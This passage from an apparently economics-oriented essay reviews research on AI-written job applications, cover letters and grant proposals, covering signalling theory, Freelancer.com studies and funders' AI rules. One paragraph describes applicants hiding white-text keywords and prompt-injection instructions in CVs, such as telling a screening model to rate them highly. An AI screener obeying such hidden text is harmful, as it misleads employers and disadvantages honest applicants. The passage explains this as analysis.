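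Between these extremes, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk conveys information in coarse categories, and can convey more as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Suppose that ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that every applicant wants the employer to overestimate her by 0.1. Precise claims aren't credible, because everyone would inflate them. But applicants can credibly say "below 0.3", which the employer reads as 0.15 on average, or "above 0.3", which the employer reads as 0.65. An applicant at exactly 0.3 wants the employer to think 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she is indifferent. Everyone below her does best with the lower claim, and everyone above her with the higher one. If applicants wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, cheap talk would convey nothing about their ability.

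Sobel (2007) applies this to hiring in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides. Cheap talk about quality can't inform the receiver if every sender wants the same response. "I am an excellent analyst" is therefore uninformative once it takes no effort to say well. "I can't work on Sundays" and "I would prefer the Leeds office" remain informative, because lying about them would hurt the applicant as well as the employer. Emails between colleagues are mostly like these last two statements. The project manager in the previous section, for example, had no wish to deceive her director.

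Using a language model to write a cover letter moves it some way from costly signal towards cheap talk. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) found that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, communication comes arbitrarily close to the pure cheap-talk case, with no sudden break. Employers could still overreact by ignoring what the letter says. Farrell and Rabin point out that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality, but an employer who did so would miss the note about Sundays along with the flattery.

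### Does cheap writing destroy the signal?

The argument that it does rests on four premises:

1. Tailored letters used to cost weaker applicants more.
2. The difference in cost reflected ability at the job.
3. A model brings everyone's cost down to about the same low level.
4. Apart from the signal, better writing is of no use to the employer.

Anyone who concludes that the world is worse off also has to assume that the sorting we lost was worth more than the effort we now save.

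AI may not reduce the effort of writing to the same level for everyone. In Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), AI saves weaker applicants more effort, but stronger ones still need somewhat less. Suppose that one round of tailoring used to take the stronger applicant 10 units of effort and the weaker one 30, and now takes them 2 and 3. If the gain is still worth 20 units, one round no longer separates the two. Seven rounds do, because they take the stronger applicant 14 units and the weaker one 21. The employer learns as much as before, but the stronger applicant now spends 14 units instead of 10. Vaccari shows that AI can lower welfare in this way even when ability remains fully revealed. If standing out takes more effort than it is worth, both kinds of applicant submit the same thing, the weaker using AI and the stronger writing by hand.

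This escalation can only happen if people have room to increase their effort. Spence gives the example of education that comes only in units of one or three. One unit distinguishes nobody and three aren't worth getting, so no signal works. Cover letters seem closer to that case, because after two or three rounds of tailoring there isn't much left to tailor, and a seventh would make the letter worse. Vaccari's result probably applies better to portfolios or work samples, which can keep improving with more work.

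The difference in effort may also have had little to do with ability at the job. Writing a letter is easier for someone who grew up speaking the language, or whose parents had written many such letters, but neither makes her a better accountant. If 40% of good accountants and 40% of bad ones write easily, and only they send tailored letters, a tailored letter leaves the chance that its sender is good at 30%. An employer could still go on trusting it. Spence notes that an employer's beliefs can drive a group out of a market, and the employer then gets no experience that would correct those beliefs. A model that erases this signal removes an unfair barrier, and the employer loses nothing. For a press officer's job, though, fluency is part of the ability, and Spence observes that the same characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. There is also evidence that tailoring was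 informative, at least for coding jobs. Galdin and Silbert found that on Freelancer.com before LLMs, tailored proposals predicted successful completion of the work, largely because they reflected effort.

Better writing may be useful in itself. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton distinguish two explanations of why well-written résumés lead to more hiring. On the "signaling view", good writing indicates a good worker. On the "clarity view", it helps the employer see what the worker can do, so assistance adds information. In a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, they gave a randomly chosen group algorithmic help with their résumés. The help reduced errors, mostly among the weakest writers, and increased hiring. If errors had been a useful warning, employers should have been disappointed by some of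 the extra hires, but Vaccari's summary of the experiment mentions no evidence of lower satisfaction.

That is good evidence for the clarity view, within limits. The tool wasn't generative, so it cleaned up what jobseekers had written without adding content. A résumé also consists mostly of facts, which errors can obscure, whereas much of a cover letter is persuasion. Correction and light polishing probably make applications more informative. Full drafting is harder to defend on these grounds because the model adds claims.

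Spence showed that signalling can leave everyone worse off than if nobody signalled. If the applicants are split evenly between the two groups, an employer who sees no signals pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets 2 minus a signalling cost of more than 0.5, so both end up with less than 1.5. When Group II, the abler group, is a minority, its members can come out ahead, but requiring a stronger signal still improves the sorting "not one bit" and only uses up more effort.

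Sorting does have value when the wrong person in a job does it badly. Galdin and Silbert weighed that value against the effort of writing by simulating the Freelancer.com market with applications that took no effort to write and carried no signal. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, employers' rose by less than 1%, and the sum fell by 1%. The effort saved didn't quite make up for the lost signal, but it isn't clear that this holds elsewhere. Before LLMs, more than three quarters of the applications whose timing they could measure took under two minutes, which leaves little effort to save. A cover letter for a permanent post can take hours, though a bad hire there also does more damage. The simulation also removes the signal entirely. *Signaling in the Age of AI* examined the real change, in which employers turned to other evidence, and found no effect on matching rates or wages.

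Visible effort in writing becomes a weaker signal once enough senders use models, whether the reader is a person or a model.

### When reading costs nothing either

Reading was expensive too. A recruiter with 300 letters and one afternoon has to decide which of them deserve a proper look. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models this decision for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it unchecked. Let ρ be the author's reputation, meaning the probability that the paper is correct. Using a correct result is worth V, using a wrong one does damage D, and verifying costs c. The payoffs are:

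- ignore: 0
- verify: ρV − c
- trust: ρV − (1 − ρ)D

With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, readers ignore authors whose reputation is below 0.2, verify those between 0.2 and 0.9, and trust the rest. When writing takes less effort, more papers compete for the same attention, which raises c. At c = 0.5, readers verify only authors between 0.5 and 0.75. At c = 2/3, they verify nobody, so they ignore unknown authors and trust established ones without checking their work.

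The process reverses if the effort needed to verify falls proportionally faster than the effort needed to write. Automatic readers don't guarantee this, because reading a document doesn't verify it. Kuhle means verification such as checking a proof or reproducing an analysis, and the equivalent for a job applicant is a call to her former manager or a supervised test. A model that gives her letter 7 out of 10 has done neither. It has only made the letter very easy to read, when its contents also take very little effort to produce.

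The writer's time and the reader's patience used to limit length. Proposals written with Freelancer.com's AI tool averaged 155 words, against 89 before LLMs, according to Galdin and Silbert. A human employer has to read the additional 66 words and may hold them against the applicant. If a model reads the proposal, the applicant can add every qualification that could match a criterion without annoying a reader. Proposals longer than a human reader would tolerate would be an interaction effect between AI writing and AI reading. The Freelancer.com figures can't show whether this happens, because they compare only ways of writing.

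Time spent reading also told applicants something about the employer. An employer had reason to spend ten minutes on an applicant's letter if it was seriously considering her, but not if it had already filled the post. A reply that mentioned something she had written therefore showed that she had been in the running, or at least that someone had read her letter. A model can now write such a reply to all 300 applicants, so she loses evidence of the employer's interest, just as the employer lost evidence of hers. If she expects a model to score her letter, she also has less reason to spend an afternoon on it, because care that would have impressed a person helps her only where the scoring criteria reward it.

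## Hiring: what happened to the cover letter

Freelancer.com is a good place to test these arguments because it records what every applicant wrote, who got the job, and often how long each applicant spent writing. An employer posts a small task, such as building a website, and workers answer with a price and a short proposal, which serves as a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that drafts a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who has used it.

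### Tailored proposals before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They needed a measure of tailoring that would mean the same thing before and after ChatGPT's release, so they had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, compare proposals with their job posts and give 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has evidently read the details of the post. The other four concern general quality: relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counts double, and the total runs from 0 to 18:

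signal = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

A worker who pastes the same excellent pitch into every application gets full marks for general quality and none for tailoring, for a score of 5.1. If she also does an adequate job on all five tailoring criteria, she scores 11.6. The average proposal before LLMs scored 5.2, and the average proposal written with the site's button scored 11.9.

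Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application, which averaged about a minute and a half before LLMs. When the same worker took longer, her proposal was usually more tailored.

Before LLMs, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as cutting her bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a $15 cut. Employers valued evidence that the worker had read the post, but they had never put a detectable value on the general criteria.

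They had good reason to. Among workers hired before LLMs, each extra point of signal was associated with a 1.7-point rise in the percentage who finished the job and got five stars. After LLMs, the association was zero. But the time a worker spent on her application still predicted success. Doubling that time was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points before LLMs and 3.2 after. Careful applicants were still doing better work, but employers could no longer recognise them by their proposals. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer were less tailored.

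Employers in 2024 were therefore still paying $15 for something that no longer predicted a five-star job. They may have been slow to notice, or they may have learned something from the proposals that star ratings don't capture. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 hires, enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the old one but not a weak one.

Two things could distort the comparison. The jobs and the applicants changed over three and a half years for reasons besides LLMs. The scoring model could also be biased toward machine-written text, although in a small check its scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

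### What the button did

*Signaling in the Age of AI*, by Cui, Dias and Ye, helps with both problems. It covers 5.8 million proposals for programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site between January and September 2023. It measures tailoring by counting the words that a proposal shares with the job post, without using a language model. Rare words get more weight, so sharing the name of an unusual programming tool counts for more than sharing "website".

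Only some workers had the button, so Cui, Dias and Ye could compare how the two groups changed after its launch. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, but many workers with access rarely used the button. The estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Weaker writers gained most, and a worker whose earlier proposals were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much as the average worker.

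The effect on callbacks, meaning private messages from the employer, is less certain. Access seems to have raised a worker's chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points, from a base of 7.4%. This estimate assumes that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend, but those with access had been sending 19 proposals per active week and the others only two. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch. Even a modest difference in trends would erase the result, and Cui, Dias and Ye now call it suggestive.

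The change in employers' behaviour is much clearer. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, starting in the first month, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for the rest, as you would expect if experience helps people notice that a signal has changed.

Workers who didn't use the button were affected too. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for proposals drafted with the button and by 36% for those drafted without it. Some of the latter were presumably written with ChatGPT, so the 36% isn't a clean estimate of the loss to workers who wrote their own. But an employer who can't tell AI-written proposals from human-written ones has to discount both, so a worker who still spends ten minutes writing a proposal gets less credit for it because her competitors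 use AI.

Employers turned to reputation instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, a summary of past reviews, grew by 22%. The September 2025 version of *Signaling in the Age of AI* put the increase at 5%, so its size depends a good deal on the method. Galdin and Silbert also found a shift towards reputation. One standard deviation of reputation was worth as much as a $28 price cut before LLMs and a $46 cut afterwards.

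Part of this may come from how the site orders applicants rather than from trust. It lists them by reputation, so an employer who stops reading sooner will favour reputable workers without meaning to. Either way, newcomers are worse off, because they have no reviews and a good proposal used to be one of the few ways to make up for that. Reputation is also a poor substitute for the information in proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals used to reveal.

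Workers sent most of the button's drafts with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is about two thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted proposals. This is a correlation, and workers may edit more when a job suits them. It is also surprising given Galdin and Silbert's finding that slower AI-assisted proposals were less tailored. If both findings hold, editing helps for some reason other than a closer match to the job post.

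### A simulated market without letters

The most quoted figures on AI and job applications come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They used only data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability, the lowest pay each would accept for the job, and how much employers would pay for ability. They then removed the proposals, so that simulated employers saw only price and characteristics such as reputation and country.

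In that market, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5%, from $108 to $103 per job, and the total gains to workers and employers fall by 1%. Able workers lose partly because they tend to charge more and can no longer justify the price with a good proposal. The most able and most expensive workers are 24% less likely to be hired.

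These numbers are a counterfactual, computed from the market before ChatGPT by assuming that writing no longer conveyed anything about ability. They don't measure what happened afterward. Employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight, and they could message applicants before deciding.

The data from the later period neither confirm nor refute the prediction about pay. The average winning bid fell by about 5% between Galdin and Silbert's two periods, from $113 to $108, but applications per job also more than doubled, which could push prices down by itself. Cui, Dias and Ye found no effect on wages, as mentioned in the previous section, but that finding covers only the first five months after the button's launch.

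### Better letters, but no more interviews

Freelance coding jobs last a few hours or days, and the proposals take a minute or two to write. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026, studied something closer to an ordinary application. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited 137 students who were about to graduate from two Dutch universities and were looking for work. Each had an hour to write a cover letter for a real entry-level job description from Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company then graded each application without knowing about the experiment. The best letters won up to €500, and the recruiters could ask to meet strong candidates.

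ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, with the largest gains for weaker applicants. The introductions and closings improved most. The recruiters cared more about clarity and the section on motivation, but neither improved by a statistically significant amount. Applicants had asked for text on motivation in 73% of the conversations with ChatGPT.

Letters written with ChatGPT had 37% fewer language errors, but they used longer words and scored 12% lower on a standard readability measure. Abbas Nejad and colleagues think the two effects on clarity cancelled out.

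The recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview applicants who had used ChatGPT, but with so few applicants, the estimate is compatible with anything from less than half to more than double the odds of a likely interview. The study could not have detected an improvement of 5%, like the one Cui, Dias and Ye tentatively found for callbacks. The contrast between the sections of the letter is also uncertain, because the estimated gain for motivation (0.15) is not far below the gain for introductions (0.25). The students were also using GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2024 and is far weaker than what applicants use now.

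In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded five letters each. Some knew which letters ChatGPT had helped to write, some knew only that it had helped with a few, and some knew nothing. Those who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Those who knew which letters were assisted didn't grade them lower, but they were more likely to offer interviews to people who had written without help, especially when the letter was good. However, all the letters came from a pool of twelve, and the conclusion about good letters depends on the four in the top third for quality, two written with ChatGPT and two without.

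### What happens if everybody uses a model?

Abbas Nejad and colleagues also built a model of the job market, and its results differ from Galdin and Silbert's when every applicant uses an LLM. In the Dutch model, an LLM improves weak letters more than strong ones but leaves applicants in the same order. When only some applicants use one, employers can't tell whether a decent letter came from a decent writer or from a weak writer with help, so some people end up in the wrong jobs. The loss peaks at 0.8% of total output when about 80% of applicants use LLMs, then falls to zero when everyone does, because employers know exactly how much to discount each letter. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's simulation can't make this correction because the letters no longer differ in any way that reflects ability.

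As with polished emails, the effect could be a shift, in which better applicants still send better letters when everyone has help, or a collapse, in which they don't. The evidence from Freelancer.com points towards collapse. Among proposals written with the button, workers who took more time produced *less* tailored ones, so at least by that measure, more effort no longer meant a better proposal. But this evidence covers only one tool, with a single button. An able applicant who gives a chatbot detailed facts about her work and rejects its first three attempts may still stand out.

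### When help makes applicants easier to judge

The best case for AI assistance remains the résumé experiment from the previous section, which Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton ran in the summer of 2021. Jobseekers who got help were 8% more likely to find work (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). Employers privately rated the workers they hired from this group 8.84 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.835 for the control group.

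The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because only about one in fourteen hires in the assisted group was an *extra* hire, and the average would hardly move even if employers regretted those. The confidence interval for the group's average goes down to 8.74, and the extra hires would need ratings of about 7.5, more than a full point below normal, to bring the average that low. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton are more confident, and calculate that they would probably have noticed if the extra hires had been 0.2 standard deviations worse. Still, the ratings do rule out a large number of disastrous hires.

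Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, explain how the same technology could make applicants either harder or easier to judge. What matters is whether it improves the applications of experts or non-experts more. Suppose that readers score applications out of 10:

| | Expert | Non-expert | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent in English, no AI | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Fluent in English, with AI | 9 | 8 | 1 |
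| Weak English, no AI | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Weak English, with AI | 9 | 7 | 2 |

These numbers are invented. The AI gives the non-expert knowledge she lacks, which narrows the gap between her and the expert when both write fluently. When their English is weak, the AI also lets the expert show knowledge that her writing had hidden, and the gap grows.

In the hiring and start-up investing experiments in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, giving senders access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4–9% less accurate overall, but more accurate about senders from non-English-speaking countries. According to the paper's September 2025 version, the employers knew which applicants had used AI. Real employers rarely know this, and accuracy could fall further when they have to guess.

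### Why the studies disagree

Some of these findings only seem to disagree, because a tool can help the person who uses it and still make everyone's letters less informative. If one applicant in fifty improves her letter, she may get an interview that would have gone to someone else, but if all fifty do, the number of interviews stays the same and the employer has a harder time choosing. The résumé experiment and the estimate for callbacks on Freelancer.com are about the benefit to individual applicants, while the falling value of tailoring is about the effect of widespread use.

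The studies also differ in the kind of help, the kind of text and what the readers knew:

| Study | Help | Text | What readers knew about AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton | Corrections and style suggestions | Short profile | Before ChatGPT, so little reason to suspect it |
| Galdin and Silbert | Full drafting | Proposal for one job | Possible, but not who used it |
| *Signaling in the Age of AI* | Full drafting | Proposal for one job | Possible, but not who used it |
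| Abbas Nejad and colleagues | ChatGPT, used in any way | Cover letter of about 430 words | Varied between the experiments |
| Cowgill and colleagues | ChatGPT | Job applications and start-up pitches | Who had used it |

The kind of help probably matters most. The clarity view seems to hold up better when the tool corrects a letter than when it drafts one, because in drafting it writes the parts that used to show whether the applicant had read the advertisement. Even so, a chatbot may not improve clarity at all, since recruiters didn't find the Dutch letters with fewer errors any clearer.

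Profiles and proposals also serve different purposes. A worker writes her profile once and uses it for every application, so it can't show interest in a particular post. A proposal can, and employers on Freelancer.com would pay for that. Galdin and Silbert couldn't detect any effect of the general criteria on hiring before LLMs, which suggests that employers didn't also value clear writing in proposals. Clear English may matter more for a newcomer's profile than for a coding proposal, where an employer can also look at past reviews.

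### Who did the reading

In almost all of this research, people read the applications and decided whom to hire or interview. Freelancer.com's software ranks applicants, but by reputation and past performance, not by the text of their proposals. The studies therefore show what happens when human employers receive machine-written letters, but not whether a model reading the same letters would be fooled more or less often than they are.

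Employers can also use AI to interview applicants rather than to score their letters. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then judged all the interviews, together with a standardised test, and made the decisions. Interviews led by the AI produced 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Unlike a system that scores letters, the AI collected evidence for a person to assess and did not replace that person's judgement.

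Abbas Nejad and colleagues came closest to testing both sides at once. They also had ChatGPT grade the students' letters using the recruiters' criteria, without identifying the ones it had helped write. It consistently gave those letters higher scores, which the researchers call a worrying bias because many employers now use automated screening. But the human recruiters also rated the assisted letters higher, by 0.22 standard deviations, so only the amount by which ChatGPT's gap exceeds theirs would count as an interaction effect.

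## More messages, the same attention: applications and grant proposals

Congestion occurs when an extra message takes its sender little effort but leaves every other sender with less of the reader's attention. Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 50 posts, and the recruiter for each post has five hours to read applications. At first, each applicant applies for 5 posts. Then a model makes writing much faster, and everyone applies for all 50.

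| | 5 applications each | 50 applications each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications in total | 500 | 5,000 |
| Applications per post | 10 | 100 |
| Reading time per application | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Chance that an application leads to a job | 10% | 1% |
| Applicants who get a job | 50 | 50 |

Ten times as many applications produce the same 50 hires, and the recruiters know less about the people they choose. Yet no applicant gains by sending fewer. If one applicant sends 50 applications while the others send 5 each, she can expect about five offers and they can expect half an offer each. If everyone else sends 50 and she goes back to 5, she can expect a twentieth of an offer.

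The applicants may not even save time. They have reason to keep applying as long as

chance per application × value of the job > cost of an application

Suppose each applicant would spend up to 20 hours on applications to be certain of a job. If an application takes two hours, they stop at five, where a 10% chance of a job is worth two hours to them. If it takes 12 minutes, they stop at 50, where the chance is 1%, worth 12 minutes. Either way, they spend ten hours.

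### How the loop works and what would stop it

A recruiter with three minutes per application will look for a way to read fewer of them, which completes a loop:

1. Applications become quicker to write, so people send more.
2. Recruiters can't read them all, so they have software reject most of them.
3. Each application has a smaller chance of success.
4. Applicants send more to make up for it, and the recruiters rely on the software even more.

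AI on the sender's side is enough to cause congestion, and a "quick apply" button can cause it without any AI. But a recruiter who reads every application herself might close the advertisement after the first 30, which makes mass applying less worthwhile. With software that scores every application, she can leave it open. If people send more applications as a result, the increase is an interaction effect between the AI on the two sides, though nobody seems to have measured it.

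The loop stops by itself when people run out of suitable posts, as they did at 50, or when the chance of success is too small to justify a few clicks. Better screening would restore some of the lost attention, but it wouldn't create more jobs, so applicants would still have the same reason to send more. To stop the loop earlier, someone has to intervene, for example by limiting the number of applications, charging for them or making each one take effort again. Other options include lotteries and giving applicants a fixed number of tokens to mark their favourite employers.

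### How many more job applications?

Applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year and averaged 11,000 a minute in June 2025, according to New York Times figures that Fortune (2025) cites. AI tools were part of the reason.

The most dramatic claims come from Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software and so benefits if employers feel overwhelmed. Greenhouse says applicants are using AI to apply for more and more jobs while employers use it to filter them out, which its chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls an "AI doom loop". The Irish Times' *AI use creating recruitment 'doom loop' for job seekers and employers* (2025) reports that in Greenhouse's survey in Ireland, 68% of jobseekers used AI to improve applications and 82% of employers used it to help assess them. The employer figure is much higher than SHRM's 27% for AI in recruiting.

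Chain of Thought's *The AI Hiring Doom Loop*, a podcast episode with Chait, reports 22 million applications a month across more than 7,500 companies. It says that applications have risen 239% since ChatGPT's launch and that 75% fewer reach the hiring stage. If the 75% is a fall in the *share* of applications that end in a hire, the rise in applications would account for most of it, since 3.4 times as many applications with no change in hiring would lower the share by 71%. If the 239% covers all of Greenhouse's traffic, some of the increase may come from new customers.

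Chait also blames the economy. In Royle's *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (2026), he describes people paying $20 to apply for jobs in bulk. A shortage of jobs makes congestion worse even if nobody changes their behaviour. If the 50 posts in the example become 40 and everyone still sends 5 applications, each post gets 12.5 applications instead of 10. The chance that an application succeeds drops to 8%, which gives people a reason to send more.

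But fewer vacancies raise the total number of applications only if more people are looking or each person applies more often. LinkedIn's 45% increase is in the total, so one or both must have happened. Nearly half of the jobseekers in Greenhouse's 2025 survey said they were applying for more jobs than before, but that could be because they had AI or because they were desperate. These figures can't separate the two causes, which probably reinforce each other because a bad market makes people want to send more applications and AI lets them do it.

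### Writing for a machine reader

Applicants who expect software to read their CVs can hide text in them for the software to find. In "white-fonting", they add keywords in white text on a white background, which a person can't see but a program can extract. In prompt injection, the hidden text is an instruction, such as to rate the candidate highly. This can work because a model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of tokens, and may follow an instruction wherever it appears. Chain of Thought reports a 500% rise in such tricks, again citing Greenhouse, but that figure doesn't show how common they are. The tricks depend on a machine reading the CV, but applicants don't need AI to write the hidden text.

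A more ordinary kind of adaptation involves no dishonesty. The applicant uses a model to turn the job advertisement into a letter, and the employer may use one to turn the same advertisement into scoring criteria. The letter will then match the criteria well even if the applicant isn't suited to the job. To distinguish between applicants who all do this, the employer needs criteria that weren't in the advertisement.

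### The rise in grant applications

Extra applications take more time to assess in research funding, because several experts may have to read each proposal. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, received 4,807 applications for its early-career Starting Grants in October 2025, 22% more than the year before, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). A year later it received 7,710, a rise of 60%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

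Meanwhile, the scheme's budget fell from €705 million to €594 million and the number of grants from 421 to 373, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). Fewer grants and more applications together cut the success rate from 8.8% to 4.8%. With the same number of applications as before, 373 grants would have meant a rate of 7.8%, so the drop in grants explains about one percentage point of the fall and the extra applications explain the other three.

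AI is only one possible reason for those extra applications. The ERC had extended eligibility from seven to ten years after the PhD, and researchers who couldn't get funding at home or in the United States were turning to it. If applications had grown by another 22%, there would have been about 5,900, and the other 1,800 would be due to the new eligibility rule and anything else that changed that year. But the rule can't explain all of the growth, because it didn't cover Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, and applications for those rose 37% between 2024 and 2026.

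The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, said that language models help people write and format proposals much faster, but the ERC can't tell how much of the new text the models wrote. Its 2027 rules normally allow only one proposal per applicant, according to the University of South Bohemia, so the rise in proposals must come mainly from more people applying. That is consistent with AI making applications less of a burden, but also with researchers having fewer alternatives.

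Reviewers have had to give each proposal less attention. Daily Baltic reports that some panels must assess more than 250 proposals, up from 50 to 150, and that the ERC no longer requires them to discuss every project in depth. Rejected applicants also add to the next round's workload, with or without AI. About 7,300 applicants will leave this round without a grant, compared with 4,400 the year before, and many of them can apply again.

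### Limits on applications

In April 2026 the ERC tried to slow that cycle by stopping more of its unsuccessful applicants from reapplying. Researchers objected, and by the end of the month ERC (2026) had announced that it was dropping the new restrictions for grants to individual researchers but keeping some for Synergy Grants, which fund teams, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*. The objectors had a point, because panels that can fund only one proposal in twenty reject many good ones, and a ban on reapplying also shuts out applicants who were merely unlucky.

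In a policy notice, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), which funds medical research, reported evidence that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each investigator, not counting those for training and conference grants.

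NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people, so it probably does little to reduce the total number of proposals. If 1,000 people each send one more proposal than they used to, reviewers have 1,000 more to read, as many as 25 people would produce by sending 40 each. The limit allows that extra proposal for anyone who was sending five or fewer.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, began a set of eight changes in October 2026. It plans more "demand management", which usually means limiting how many proposals each university can submit. For one doctoral training award, it let each organisation lead only one proposal (Salmon, 2026, *the challenges of grant assessment reform*). Salmon notes that some people attribute the rise in demand partly to AI, but that tighter finances also add to the pressure to apply. A limit per university moves part of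 the congestion to the universities, which then have to run their own competitions, perhaps with less experience of choosing well.

UKRI will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. This addresses congestion more directly, because each new application brings another reviewer. But these reviewers may be tempted to hand the work to a model, and they are competing with the applicants they review for the same money.

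### Are AI-assisted proposals different?

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,600 confidential proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to NIH, all submitted from 2021 to 2025. Two large American universities provided the proposals, including failed ones, which researchers rarely see. The paper also examines 131,000 abstracts of projects that the two agencies funded.

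They estimated AI use from the abstracts, using Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method. AI use rose sharply from 2023, and proposals fell into two groups. One showed almost no sign of AI, and in the other, AI had modified around 10–15% of sentences. The estimate for any single abstract is rough, because the method works best on large collections.

To measure how unusual a proposal was, Qian and colleagues converted each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. They calculated each embedding's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the results from 0 to 100. They then compared proposals by the same investigator, so that permanent differences between researchers wouldn't affect the result.

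Proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to what the agency had recently funded. Funded projects at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 places lower in distinctiveness at NSF, and about 4 places lower at NIH, than those at the 25th percentile. Including the unfunded and pending proposals in the universities' data didn't change the pattern.

Similar wording doesn't seem to explain this. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the distances hardly changed, so their measure responds mostly to content. But AI may not have changed anyone's ideas. Investigators might write their ambitious proposals by hand and use a model for routine ones, which would produce the same pattern. For this reason, Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

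At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher, but at NSF the study found no significant link. NIH projects with more AI involvement also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, though they didn't produce significantly more papers that were highly cited. NIH may reward safe projects that follow a familiar template, which AI makes easier to write, but the study didn't test this explanation.

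Even if AI causes the gain at NIH, it can't help every applicant while the budget is fixed. The result also comes from proposals written with AI and reviewed, at least officially, by humans, so it doesn't show how the same proposals would do if a model scored them.

### Which side may use AI?

Most of these funders let applicants use AI but don't let reviewers use it to judge proposals. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets applicants use it for anything from translation to developing hypotheses, as long as a person is involved in every section. UKRI expects them to disclose substantial uses. Reviewers may use AI only to improve the language of their reviews, without entering any part of the proposal, and they mustn't speculate about whether the applicant used AI.

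UKRI, Wellcome, the Royal Society and four other British organisations take a similar position in the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which they revised in June 2026. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* goes further and requires applicants to declare AI use, with some exceptions. Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council* reports that the Australian funder also lets assessors use AI for grammar and readability, but not to form an opinion. SBRI Healthcare, a British funder of health technology, bars its assessors from using generative AI, even for proofreading.

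NIH comes closest to keeping AI out of both writing and reviewing proposals. Since 2023 it has barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. It accepts limited use of AI by applicants, but doesn't treat work "substantially developed by AI" as their own original ideas. If it discovers such work after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct inquiry.

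Much less is known about whether people follow these rules. NIH says it uses detection software, but such software makes mistakes. Universities also ask investigators for a promise. For example, UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* has them certify that AI didn't substantially develop their application. If abstracts are typical of whole proposals, the 10–15% that Qian and colleagues found suggests that many AI users would be within that limit.

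Breaches by reviewers are harder to find, because reading a proposal with AI leaves no trace. The Australian Research Council will ask its assessors about their AI use, but this only catches people who admit it. Reviewers are presumably more tempted to break the rule when they have more proposals to read, so the growing volume may be leading both sides to use AI in some exchanges where the rules allow only one side to.

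### When AI rejects the proposal

Funders can also use AI. The British joint statement allows them to process applications with secure AI tools but says they don't use generative AI to make funding decisions. UKRI is starting with a trial on past applications, to compare what AI would have concluded with what happened.

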